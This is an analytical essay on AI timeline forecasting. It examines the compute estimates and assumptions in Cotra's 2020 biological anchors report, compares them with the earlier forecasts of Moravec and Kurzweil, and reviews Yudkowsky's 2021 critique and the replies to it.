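The evolution anchor adds up the computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra took animals to have had neurons for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She supposed that the average ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

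She believed that engineers could do better than evolution, for example by using smaller populations and clearer tests of ability. She didn't lower her estimate to reflect this, partly because she might have left out other computation, such as simulating the DNA of early animals. She described letting the two cancel as "an easy fudge". Shulman and Bostrom had expected similar reductions and couldn't estimate their size either.

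### Which anchors were new?

| Anchor | Median training compute | Weight | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% | Kurzweil had the inputs in 1992 but didn't multiply them |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% | Brain estimate only |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% | Baum's argument that the genome is a compact program |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% | Brain estimate only |
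| Long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% | Brain estimate only |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% | Drexler; Shulman and Bostrom |

(The lifetime median here is ten times higher than 10²⁷ because Cotra later ruled out the lowest values. Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights for short and long horizons.)

The part of the report that sets out these anchors cites none of the forecasters in the last column, and Cotra's evolution estimate doesn't reuse their inputs. Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons, mostly in insects, while Cotra counted worms and multiplied by an estimate for each worm's nervous system. Her sources were an essay on the number of wild animals and a website that dates evolutionary splits. With the neuron model that needs the least computation, their inputs give 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP/s for all the animals on Earth, and hers give 10²⁵. Her calculation seems to be new, but the idea for it could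 have come from Christiano, who had discussed it in public in 2014.

Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2021 that the method "doesn't have much history", unlike climate modelling, which many experts had worked on for decades. This is a fair description of the training formula, but people had been estimating the brain's computing power for almost half a century.

### Six answers and one distribution

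Moravec and Kurzweil usually multiplied single numbers together to get a single requirement. Cotra gave each anchor a probability distribution and combined them into one spanning about 22 orders of magnitude. She hoped this would correct what she saw as an artificial split in opinion. Some people expected AI any day because computers had nearly caught up with the brain, while others thought deep learning would never produce it and put AI 70 years away. She thought that people who knew so little should spread their probability over the years in between.

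Cotra chose the weights by judgment. She thought there was a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computing, or less, would be enough to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. One reason was that AlphaStar could do much more than the first animals with neurons, even though its entire training took less computing than all the animals on Earth do in one second. She put an 80% chance on a long-horizon training run, or one using less computing, being enough, and gave the three anchors that needed the least computing 35% between them. She left 10% for the possibility that even repeating evolution's computation wouldn't be enough, and assumed that transformative AI would then not arrive this century.

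In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the economist David Roodman objects to mixing the anchors in this "ecumenical" way. Bayesian reasoning combines two normal distributions for the same quantity into one that is narrower than either, with a mean between the two that lies closer to the more precise estimate. Cotra's mixture instead keeps each anchor's peak and stays wide. Combining distributions makes sense when each is a separate measurement of the same thing, like two thermometers in one room, but the anchors are more like rival theories about how to build a mind. If the lifetime anchor is right, the evolution anchor is a huge overestimate rather than a noisy measurement of the same amount. The mixture therefore seems the better choice, although it relies entirely on weights that nobody can check.

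### Ruling out what developers could already afford

Some of the anchors implied a substantial chance that developers could already have trained a transformative model, which Cotra thought unlikely. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train, and companies would have spent far more if they had expected it to transform the economy. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to zero. Between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, she reduced the probability by less and less as the requirement rose, and she left higher requirements unchanged. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, which is why its median rose to 10²⁸ FLOP. It also removed about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and very little of the others.

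Bostrom had only noted similar evidence in his 2005 postscript, but Cotra used it to change her forecast. Her inference assumes that companies knew what to build and thought it worth paying for. If, as Moravec argued, nobody would use a supercomputer for AI, the fact that nobody has built something is only weak evidence that it is impossible. Cotra's inference is safer near 10²³ FLOP, where systems such as AlphaStar existed and clearly hadn't transformed anything, than near 10²⁶, where nobody had yet trained a model, and her gradual reduction reflects this.

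### Who pays, and how much?

Cotra then needed to estimate when a developer could afford the training. She used three trends, while the older forecasts extended only one, the price of computing.

Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years, and to stop falling after about a millionfold improvement. Recent progress had been slower than in Moravec's and Kurzweil's day, but she didn't want to assume that the slowdown would last for decades, because the older, faster trend had continued through several changes of technology. She also expected a one-off gain from chips designed for deep learning. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra considered these the least robust numbers in the report, particularly after 2040.

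Cotra based her budget on what developers might spend on the largest training run, rather than on the price of a personal computer. She assumed that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country. She estimated the doubling time from how much companies would pay for a whole project and what share would go on the final training run, and used past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project as a guide to the limit. Large budgets make more sense for training than for running a brain, because a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as customers will pay for. Moravec's objection to using a supercomputer to imitate one person doesn't apply to training for this reason.

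The third trend was algorithmic progress, the fall in the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. Cotra relied heavily on *AI and Efficiency*, an OpenAI study of image classifiers. According to Epoch AI, the study found a 44-fold improvement between 2012 and 2018, which implies a halving time of little more than a year. Cotra assumed a much slower rate for transformative AI, with requirements halving every 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor, because improving a program on a narrow, well-defined test should be easier than improving it on something as vague as transforming the economy. That is a sensible reason to expect slower progress, but it doesn't establish how much slower. Hadshar notes that Cotra had spent very little time on this forecast.

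At Cotra's rate, gains from algorithms are about 70% to 125% as large as gains from cheaper hardware, close to the 50% to 100% that Grace found in 2013. Like Grace's data, the OpenAI study's results come from tasks that programs could already do, not from progress towards a system that didn't exist yet.

A rough calculation for 2050 shows how much each trend contributes:

1. A dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. Twelve doublings in 30 years raise that to about 4 × 10²⁰.
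2. Spending on one training run reaches 1% of American GDP in the early 2040s. If the economy grows by 3% a year, the limit is about $500 billion in 2050, the same amount that Christiano had guessed in 2014.
3. That budget buys about 2 × 10³² FLOP.
4. If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, they make this worth 4,000 times as much, or nearly 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods.

The total is about 30 times the medium-horizon median and a hundredth of the long-horizon one. Without the improvement in algorithms, it would be 2 × 10³², only modestly above the short-horizon median. Whether the medium-horizon anchor, to which Cotra gave the most weight, is affordable by mid-century therefore depends on algorithmic improvement, the trend she had studied least.

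The forecast is about as sensitive to the brain estimate as the old argument was. If the brain does ten times as much computing as Cotra thought, the model needs ten times as many FLOP per subjective second and ten times as many parameters, which means more training examples. Training compute then rises about 63-fold. While all three trends continue, the amount of training a developer can afford doubles about every nine months, so the delay is about five years. After spending reaches its limit, the delay is about seven. In the old argument, with a two-year doubling time, a tenfold error shifted the forecast by 6.6 years. The new forecast is much more sensitive to the horizon, and increasing it from one second to a billion seconds adds between 23 and 36 years.

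### The dates

Cotra's best-guess model put the chance of transformative AI at 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 50% by 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives "almost 80%" by 2100. More cautious inputs moved the median to about 2090, and more aggressive ones moved it to about 2040.

According to Epoch AI, she thought the model overstated the chance of AI arriving by very early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chance of it arriving by late ones, because researchers would probably have found other routes to AI by then. Her own estimates at the time were still close to the model's, with a median of about 2050 and a 15% chance by 2036. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%, so the report supported what Open Philanthropy already believed. By 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened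 With Bio Anchors?* judged that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

One way to test a forecasting method is to ask what it would have predicted in the past. In *Bio Anchors*, a copy of the earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, an imaginary Open Philanthropy spokesman tells Yudkowsky that the report tries to show this, and that the same method "would also have pointed to around 2050" in earlier years. The essay is retelling a dialogue that a critic invented, so the line is weak evidence of what Cotra calculated.

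Even if the claim is accurate, the test is less demanding than it sounds. Extending a steady trend from 2010 gives the same date as extending it from 2020, whether or not the target is right, so agreement shows only that the trend held. But the price trend had slowed since the late 1990s. A forecaster at that time who combined Moravec's one-year doubling time with Cotra's anchors and other assumptions would have expected transformative AI well before 2050.

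## Assumptions the 2020 reports kept from the older forecasts

Cotra revised the older forecasts considerably, above all by estimating the computing power needed to train a system as well as to run it. But she and Carlsmith kept six assumptions that Moravec and Kurzweil had relied on, and gave new arguments for some of them. The table grades each version of these assumptions as defended, stated without a defence, or unmentioned.

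| Assumption | Moravec and Kurzweil | The 2020 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Enough computation can do whatever the brain does | Defended, from the retina | Stated |
| Operations per second are the right measure | Defended, with a check on memory | Stated, with a warning |
| The brain's figure indicates what a machine will need | Defended | Defended |
| The system follows soon after the computing is affordable | Defended | Defended |
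| Matching a person is the threshold that matters | Stated | Defended |
| Hardware prices keep falling for decades | Defended | Defended, briefly |

### Can a computer do what a brain does?

In 1998 Moravec asked how far computers had to go before they were "powerful enough to approximate the human intellect", which presupposes that some amount of power is enough. His evidence was that a robot vision program could match the output of the retina. Carlsmith makes the same assumption openly and declines to argue for it. He frames it in terms of tasks, which he defines as specified relationships between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition in six hours. The definition doesn't include consciousness, so someone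 who thinks no computer could have experiences can still accept the assumption.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, both on Carlsmith's list of sceptics, raise an objection that does concern tasks. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Lucas and Penrose argue that a mathematician can see that such a statement is true, and so can do something no computer can. The usual reply is that the mathematician knows the statement is true only if the system is consistent, and may be no more able than the computer to know whether it is.

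Even if Lucas and Penrose are right, their argument does not refute the forecast, because an AI could transform the economy without the mathematical insight they say computers lack. Carlsmith could have made that point in a paragraph. He inherited the assumption without arguing for it, but calling it "unexamined" is too harsh because he told his readers so.

### One number for computing power

Moravec compared brains and computers by memory as well as speed, and thought one megabyte for each MIPS was the natural ratio. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and communication capacity. He calls this a "key limitation", since arithmetic units sit idle when a machine can't store its data or move it fast enough. As he understands it, FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling. Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store all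 the synaptic weights. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

Carlsmith used FLOP/s anyway mainly because Cotra's model required a figure in that unit. Open Philanthropy had also begun its inquiry with that measure, and sticking to it kept a broad investigation manageable. Those are good reasons for choosing a topic, but they don't show that arithmetic is the scarce resource.

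A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Cotra's transformative model does 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Carlsmith's example of a current chip, Nvidia's V100, did about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. A hundred of them, for $1 million, would be fast enough to run the model at human speed. But a V100 had at most 32 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 600 terabytes, which would fill nearly 19,000 chips and cost almost $190 million. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, the V100 had about a three-thousandth of the memory it would need to match Moravec's ratio.

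The memory shortage is less serious for a company that runs many copies, because the copies can share one set of parameters. The 19,000 chips are fast enough to run nearly 190 copies. Training is similar, because the computer can process many examples with the same parameters. Memory, which Moravec checked and Cotra did not, is therefore a bigger problem for his forecast of one cheap machine than for her forecast of one huge training run.

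Cotra's forecast depends more on how well developers can divide training among machines. Filan pointed out to her that a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would take 10⁵ days, or nearly 300 years, on a computer doing 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Cotra answered that with 100 million training examples, it is often most effective to process 100,000 at a time, so the model needs only 1,000 sequential updates. A developer can then finish sooner by using more machines, as long as the machines can exchange results quickly enough.

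Cotra thought this would probably work for the anchors that most resemble existing training, but was unsure about the evolution anchor and the longest horizons. If each example lasts a subjective year, 1,000 sequential updates take 1,000 subjective years, so the model would have to run 1,000 times faster than a person to finish in one calendar year. She expected long-horizon training to need thousands of passes through the network every second, and each pass has to move the parameters to the arithmetic units again. The price per FLOP doesn't show whether any machine could make that many passes per second.

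Open Philanthropy knew about the issue. Its *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* records that Carlsmith and Christiano spent much of their time on estimates based on communication in the brain. Carlsmith's report gave such estimates, including the one from AI Impacts, a brief section and said that he hadn't vetted them. His warning had little effect on the forecast, because Cotra still priced training in dollars per FLOP. Of the six assumptions, this one comes closest to being "inherited unexamined", though that charge applies to Cotra's use of the measure, not to Carlsmith's report.

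### From "enough" to "expected"

Moravec assumed a machine would need as much computing power as the brain. Carlsmith asked the narrower question of how much would be enough. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹. He compared the problem to estimating how many bricks it takes to bridge a river when the only example is one existing bridge. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

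Cotra needed an expected figure, and centred hers on 10¹⁶ with about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. Carlsmith's conclusion doesn't supply an expected figure, because by "enough" he means enough for someone who already has the right program. Training might find a program that is much less efficient than the brain, which would raise the requirement. The requirement could also be far lower, since the bridge argument doesn't rule out a much smaller machine. By Cotra's formula, a model ten thousand times smaller would take about 16 million times less computing to train.

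Cotra doubted that such a small model would be enough, because it would have to be much more efficient than anything natural selection had found. In Christiano's comparisons of other technologies, artificial devices were less efficient, typically using 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. When Filan asked how blind evolution could outperform intelligent designers, Cotra said that evolution had worked on eyes for billions of years, while a tiny fraction of humanity had worked on cameras for about a century.

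This is a reasonable starting point, but energy per task is an odd stand-in for arithmetic per task. The result also depends on what the comparison includes. A commenter on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* objected to counting the gut's inefficiency against the brain, or the solar panels' inefficiency against a processor.

Cotra also compared AI systems with animals. She reasoned that if the brain is a good guide, the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which didn't seem obviously wrong to her. Astral Codex Ten reports her view that DeepMind's StarCraft player used about as much computing as a honeybee and seemed about equally impressive, and asks, "Impressive at what?" The test is weak by Cotra's own standards. She told Filan that she had avoided forecasting from how impressive AI seemed because people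 couldn't agree on how to measure it.

Christiano's view of the brain gives better support. He expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. If so, a machine would need nearly as much computing power as the brain to perform those tasks. Carlsmith reported this view but said he hadn't investigated it.

It helps Cotra less than it seems to. Her transformative model doesn't have to do everything a person can, and it might be able to skip the tasks at which the brain is most efficient. Brains are extremely inefficient at arithmetic, as Moravec often pointed out, and nobody knew whether research and office work are more like arithmetic or vision. Another commenter on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* thought that a very efficient brain would be more likely to work differently from feed-forward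 neural networks. In that case, engineers using such networks might need far more computing power than the brain has, and the brain's efficiency would be a reason to raise the estimate.

Astral Codex Ten raises a more basic objection, that the brain's computing power might be as irrelevant to AI as the moon's size is to building spaceships. Its example is a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. Because the moon travels through space, he measures the moon, extends the trend in the size of ships, and forecasts space travel for the year when ships get that big.

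The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the moon's size doesn't keep it moving through space, whereas computation is plausibly how a brain does its work, and more computation had been improving AI for years. But this shows only that the amount of computation is relevant, and an estimate of it can still be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting bounds. That defence fits Carlsmith's claim that a certain amount of computing power is enough, which is itself a bound. It fits Cotra's median date of 2052 less well, because a median requires her extra step. She argued for that step, and her figure isn't simply the brain's, so it is wrong to say she carried the old number over unexamined. Her reasons justify the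 wide range better than its centre.

### Does the system follow the hardware?

Moravec argued from the history of AI that computer power was the pacing factor. Carlsmith describes a mechanism in which developers use computing and data to train a program that they "wouldn't otherwise know how to make". A forecaster who counts the resources needed for training therefore quantifies some of the work that Moravec left to researchers.

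Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes Cotra's framework as treating compute as "a key bottleneck", a milder claim than Moravec's. Cotra allowed researchers roughly two to five years of effort to work out how to use the computing power. She also assumed that they would have suitable data and training environments, though she knew that a shortage of either could cause a delay.

The environments could be a large omission. In one form of long-horizon training that Cotra imagined, many copies of a model would compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds for several subjective years at a time. Someone would have to build those worlds, though she expected running them to take much less computing than running the models. Finney had guessed that in evolving a mind, the environment would take more computing than the minds in it.

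Software can lag behind hardware for decades, as the worm *C. elegans* shows. It has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Cotra put a nematode's nervous system at about 10,000 FLOP/s, which is less than Moravec's PDP-10 could probably have managed in the 1970s. Yet Carlsmith found in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. This is a problem for Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain. It is less of a problem for Cotra, because a developer can train a network without understanding what each of its parts does.

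But a training run can succeed only if the kind of network it adjusts is capable of the task. *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (April 2022) argues that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that is practical to search and contains one capable of general intelligence. If the set leaves out such a design, the search won't find one even with as much computing as evolution used, so the evolution anchor would no longer put a limit on the date.

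Cotra put the chance of needing more computing than the evolution anchor at 10%. She thought 25% was also defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%. A commenter on the review thought 5% was generous, took the reviewer's figure to be about 50%, and attributed the disagreement to differing intuitions. That seems broadly right, but it gives too little weight to Cotra's evidence that simple training methods had already produced useful abilities, including language, with far less computing than evolution used.

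Cotra also relies on this assumption to rule out the compute requirements that would be least expensive to meet, because nobody has yet built a transformative model. She told Filan that if such a model cost $1 million to train, someone would almost certainly have trained one, while at $30 billion she saw no strong evidence either way. This reasoning holds only if a system follows quickly once the computing is affordable. Doubting that assumption moves the forecast later, but it also weakens her reason for ruling out early dates, which moves the forecast earlier.

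*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* calls her actual claims quite modest but questions whether the model should narrow anyone's uncertainty about dates by much. Cotra thought the uncertainty outside her model was considerable, though smaller than the 22 orders of magnitude inside it. This assumption got more scrutiny in 2020 than in any of the older forecasts. The part about data and environments, which she mentioned but didn't build into the dates, remains weak.

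### Why a person?

Moravec and Kurzweil wanted to know when machines would equal people, and saw little need to explain why that was the important moment. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth, without mentioning human ability. But to have something to estimate, she had to decide what kind of model would have that effect, and she brought human ability back in to do so.

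Her answer was a "virtual human", a program that could do any remote job about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a person. She told Filan that this seemed "sufficient if not quite necessary". A transformative model might be superhuman at some things and weaker than people at others, but she didn't think a model that was much worse than people in many ways would be enough.

Cotra saw two ways for a single model to greatly speed up growth. It could replace workers across much of the economy, which would require it to learn new jobs as quickly as people do. Or it could accelerate research on some other powerful technology. For that, it would have to learn its way around an unfamiliar field with little help, since human researchers couldn't keep up with it.

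The obvious objection is that a collection of narrow systems might have a large effect on the economy before any one of them matched a human worker, in which case the forecast would be predicting the wrong event. Cotra's own list of work for models with short horizons includes telemarketing, booking appointments, finding citations and tying knots in factories. Her threshold holds up fairly well against this objection because it requires output to grow by about 30% every year. If machines took over 5% of all work and the workers moved to other jobs, output would rise by roughly 5%, once. Narrow systems would have to cover most of the economy, or most of research, to meet the threshold.

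Cotra also had a practical reason for using the brain. People who judged progress by AI's achievements had given her forecasts ranging from a few years to a thousand years, the longest on the argument that machines had automated only 0.1% of jobs. An estimate of the brain's computing power at least gave them a common scale. That makes the brain a convenient threshold but doesn't show that it is the right one.

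Writers can also easily return to the older target without noticing. In his summary of the method, Karnofsky asks when someone will pay to train a brain-sized model to perform "the hardest tasks humans do", which is a more demanding target than Cotra's.

### Decades of cheaper hardware

Moravec had answered the engineers who expected chip progress to end, and Kurzweil had argued that a new technology always takes over from an exhausted one. Cotra also assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper, but she was more cautious than either, with prices halving every 2.5 years and levelling off after about 50 years. Astral Codex Ten says she admitted that prices had recently been halving only every three or four years, and that she expected the faster trend to return partly because she had heard good things about upcoming chips.

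*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* lists several objections from forecasters in XPT, the tournament whose results Hadshar compared with Cotra's inputs: physical limits, the growing difficulty of further progress, rare materials, catastrophes, and a shift in chip design towards improving memory. Cotra discussed some of these but not rare materials or memory. The omission of memory matters because it connects two of the inherited assumptions. If designers focus on moving data faster, computers may become much more useful while the price of a FLOP hardly changes, and a forecast in dollars per FLOP would not reflect the improvement.

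The same analysis nevertheless gives the tournament's forecasts little weight, because those for 2024 and 2030 already looked very wrong, and settles on a rate close to Cotra's. Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years for chips sold from 2023 to 2025 is shorter than she assumed. This supports her forecast for the 2020s but is very weak evidence about the 2040s, where she trusted her numbers least.

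A mistake about prices also changes Cotra's forecast less than it changes the older ones. If the price of computing halves every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, a 30-year wait in the three-step argument becomes 42 years. In Cotra's model, a dollar would buy about a tenth as much computing in 2050 as she expected, but continued improvements in algorithms and growth in budgets would make up the difference in about five years. Astral Codex Ten tried the 3.5-year figure together with slower economic growth, a spending limit one tenth as high, faster algorithmic progress and different weights on the anchors. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065.

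## 2021 and 2022: was it the same argument again?

In December 2021 Yudkowsky argued that Cotra had repeated a mistake at least as old as Moravec's 1988 book. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is a series of imaginary conversations in which each new forecaster claims to have found what the last one got wrong. Moravec estimates the computing power needed to run a brain. "Somebody on the Internet" objects that this leaves out the computation needed to produce one, and adds up the computation that evolution did. A character called OpenPhil then replaces evolution with the training of a neural network. Yudkowsky answers that this is almost what the last person tried, with "deep learning training runs instead of biological evolution". He thinks the mistake is to base the forecast on any biological quantity, so choosing a better one doesn't help.

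Kurzweil fits this sequence badly. He comes after Moravec in the essay but estimates the same quantity, and Yudkowsky's complaint about him, though a good one, concerns the price curve rather than the brain. After a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked Kurzweil why computing should keep getting cheaper at the old rate once machines as smart as people, and thousands of times faster, were doing the research. Kurzweil replied that their faster research was what would keep the trend going.

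Yudkowsky doesn't claim that Open Philanthropy copied anyone. He thinks nearly everyone makes this mistake, so sharing it with earlier forecasters wouldn't prove copying. The links through Christiano are much better evidence that Open Philanthropy's method came from earlier forecasts. But if the method is broken, it is broken whether a forecaster borrowed it or invented it independently.

### The missing curve

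According to Yudkowsky, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing they need given what they know. AI arrives in the first year t in which

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Here H is the available computing, K is knowledge, and R is the computing required at that level of knowledge. R falls as K grows, so the two sides must meet eventually. But forecasters have a graph only for H. In his view, the brain shows how much computing evolution needed with methods very unlike ours, which isn't a point on the curve they want, that of R against K. He compares them to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

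He also has a joke version, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Someone who calculates that the required IQ is now 200, and that the cleverest people have 190, would conclude that the world has 15 years left. Even if the law were exactly true, that answer would be worthless, because nobody has any idea whether the required IQ is 200. His reply to Cotra's mixture of six anchors is that estimating the figure in five different ways and averaging the results wouldn't help either.

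McCarthy and Hanson had each raised a version of this objection with Moravec before the essay appeared, and he never supplied a model of how research progresses.

Cotra's model does account for advances in knowledge, since its computing requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years as algorithms improve. Yudkowsky has his OpenPhil character point this out. He replies that researchers will switch to methods that use computing differently, rather than just run the same kind of training more efficiently, and that a smooth trend can't represent this. As a test, he applies her rate to the past. It seems to imply that researchers could have matched the language model GPT-2 with techniques from before 2017 and about twice the computing, and could have built a professional-level Go program with the techniques of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computing of DeepMind's AlphaGo. He plainly thinks both are absurd.

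Cotra answered in the comments that her requirement for a given year is the computing a good team would need, given the money and two to five years to find the best method it could, rather than what that year's programs would need. By that definition, she thought a team could have reached GPT's level a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computing, and AlphaGo's level several years earlier with significantly more. This makes her model more plausible but harder to check, because the definition assumes the team will do some of the inventing.

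An unforeseen method that cut the computing needed for training a thousandfold would bring Cotra's date forward by seven or eight years while all three of her trends continue, and by 12 or 13 once spending had reached its limit. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec uses the same kind of arithmetic when he calls a thousandfold error "just 10 years of Moore's Law". (At the rate the real Moravec used in 1988, a factor of ten every five years, it would be 15.) An error of a known size shifts Cotra's date by about as little as it shifts the dates in the older forecasts, but Yudkowsky objects that nobody knows the size.

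### Twenty watts

A human brain uses about 20 watts of power, but nobody expects computers to become intelligent once engineers can supply them with 20 watts. Yudkowsky argues that forecasting AI from the brain's computation makes no more sense. The energy comparison looks silly because people know how differently brains and computers use energy. Neurons use it to pump ions across their membranes, while chips use it to switch currents with transistors. People know much less about how a brain uses computation, and nothing about how the first human-level AI will use it. Yudkowsky thinks that if they knew, they would find differences just as large and drop the computation comparison too. He concludes that reasoning from comparable resource consumption can't be valid in general, since it would justify the energy forecast equally well.

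One weakness of the analogy is that the energy anchor gives a date in the 1940s, because the first electronic computers already drew far more than 20 watts. A resource can set the date only if machines have too little of it and are getting more, which was true of computing power when Moravec wrote but was never true of electrical power.

The analogy also fits some brain estimates better than others. Moravec estimated how many instructions a vision program needed to do the retina's job, then scaled up, so he didn't have to assume that a computer would use operations as a retina does. The equivalent for energy would be to measure the power drawn by a camera and its processor, then multiply by 100,000, and nobody would expect the answer to be 20 watts. Counting synaptic signals is much closer to what Yudkowsky is mocking, since it measures what the brain uses rather than what a machine would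 need. Cotra started from such a count, then raised it tenfold for a machine, partly because of how much energy artificial devices use compared with natural ones, so the analogy is most damaging to her estimate at this step.

Karnofsky replied later that month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He said he would be interested in a forecast based on power use if the world met certain conditions:

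- There was a sensible way to exclude wasted power.
- AI systematically improved as its useful power consumption rose.
- That consumption was only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's.
- Machines were just starting to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition.
- They had seemed about as capable as insects when they used about as much power as insects.
- No better measure was available.

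He thinks there is a better measure, because extra power is useful mainly for doing extra computation.

Yudkowsky could again argue that extra computation is useful only to people who have a method that can use it. Far fewer methods could do so in 1988 than in 2020, as his own history of the field shows. When Moravec wrote *Mind Children*, a programmer wrote a chess program and ran it, usually without an enormous training phase. Even in 2007, the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the results of 107 models. There was no standard way to get better answers by using much more computing, and very deep networks didn't work. Yudkowsky therefore defends Moravec against the charge, which he has OpenPhil make, that leaving out the computation needed for training was wilful blindness.

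Cotra's argument may have the same outline as Moravec's, and both depend on a link between computing power and ability. Cotra had much better evidence for that link, because by 2020 researchers had measured how neural networks improve with more computing power.

If the energy analogy ruled out every inference from computing power, it would rule out some of Yudkowsky's own claims. He is confident that someone who truly understood minds could build one as powerful as a human's with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. One of his reasons is that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can recognise something quickly only by a process of about 100 consecutive steps, with a vast number of cells working at once. A fast processor can do parallel steps one after another, but a slow parallel machine can't always do consecutive steps at once. If he is right,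 an ideal builder would need no more computing power than the brain uses. That makes the brain's computing power relevant, but his narrower point still holds, that it doesn't determine how much builders in 2030 or 2050 will need.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers had a similar argument about efficiency. He wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows. Jacob Cannell, who often writes about brains and AI hardware, disagreed and pointed out that cells copy DNA with an efficiency within about a factor of ten of the physical limit. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a reader called Vaniver accepted that neurons may be about as energy-efficient as they can be, but compared a person with a calculator. The calculator uses more energy per operation than a neuron uses per spike, but it multiplies two four-digit numbers with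 less energy overall than a person does because it needs far fewer operations. Efficient components don't guarantee an efficient method, so a forecast based on counting the brain's operations has to take the method into account.

### Always thirty years away?

Yudkowsky had a second reason for suspicion. The writer Charles Platt had observed that people always predict strong AI is thirty years away, and in 2020 Cotra gave a median of 2050. Yudkowsky suggested that a model with enough adjustable inputs will produce whatever date sounds reasonable. The table compares the dates used in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* with the dates the forecasters themselves gave for intelligent machines, rather than for the hardware.

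| Forecast | Date in the essay | Years ahead | Forecaster's date for the machines | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 2010 | 22 | About 2038 | 50 |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2023 | 30 | 2005 to 2030 | 12 to 37 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2023 (hardware) | 22 | About 2030, in his 2005 book | 25 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2050 | 30 | 2050 | 30 |

Even by the essay's dates, only two of the four forecasts look thirty years ahead, and one of those, Vinge's, may be a joke. Vinge cited Platt's observation in the talk where he made the forecast, and Yudkowsky guesses that he chose "within thirty years" as a reference to it. By the forecasters' own dates, the gaps run from about 25 to 50 years, except for Vinge's, since he gave a wide range.

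Four forecasts couldn't establish a law, particularly when a critic picked them to illustrate it. They aren't independent, since Vinge took his brain estimate from Moravec, and they don't all predict the same event. A better test is to follow one person over time, because a forecaster who fits the law must keep moving the date later. Moravec put human-level machines about 50 years away in both 1988 and 1998, which fits the law, but in 1999 he gave 2040. Kurzweil's date for a personal computer with the brain's capacity was 2012 when he wrote in 1992 and about 2020 in 1999. His 2001 essay repeated 2020, but its equations gave 2023. If 2023 is used, the machine was 20 to 22 years away in all three forecasts.

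Matthew Barnett, another commenter, used a larger sample, the predictions that AI Impacts had collected. He drew a thirty-year line through them and thought the law "pretty much empirically validated", at least for a half-serious one. Karnofsky doubted that a fitted trend would lie close to the line. Barnett then fitted one and agreed that it didn't, since it implied that a forecast made in 2020 would put AI more than thirty years away. When he left out predictions of dates after 2100, the fit looked better and the median gap was 25 years. He called that cut-off arbitrary, and removing the longest forecasts was bound to shorten the median. The data do suggest a much looser rule, that people often put AI a few decades away.

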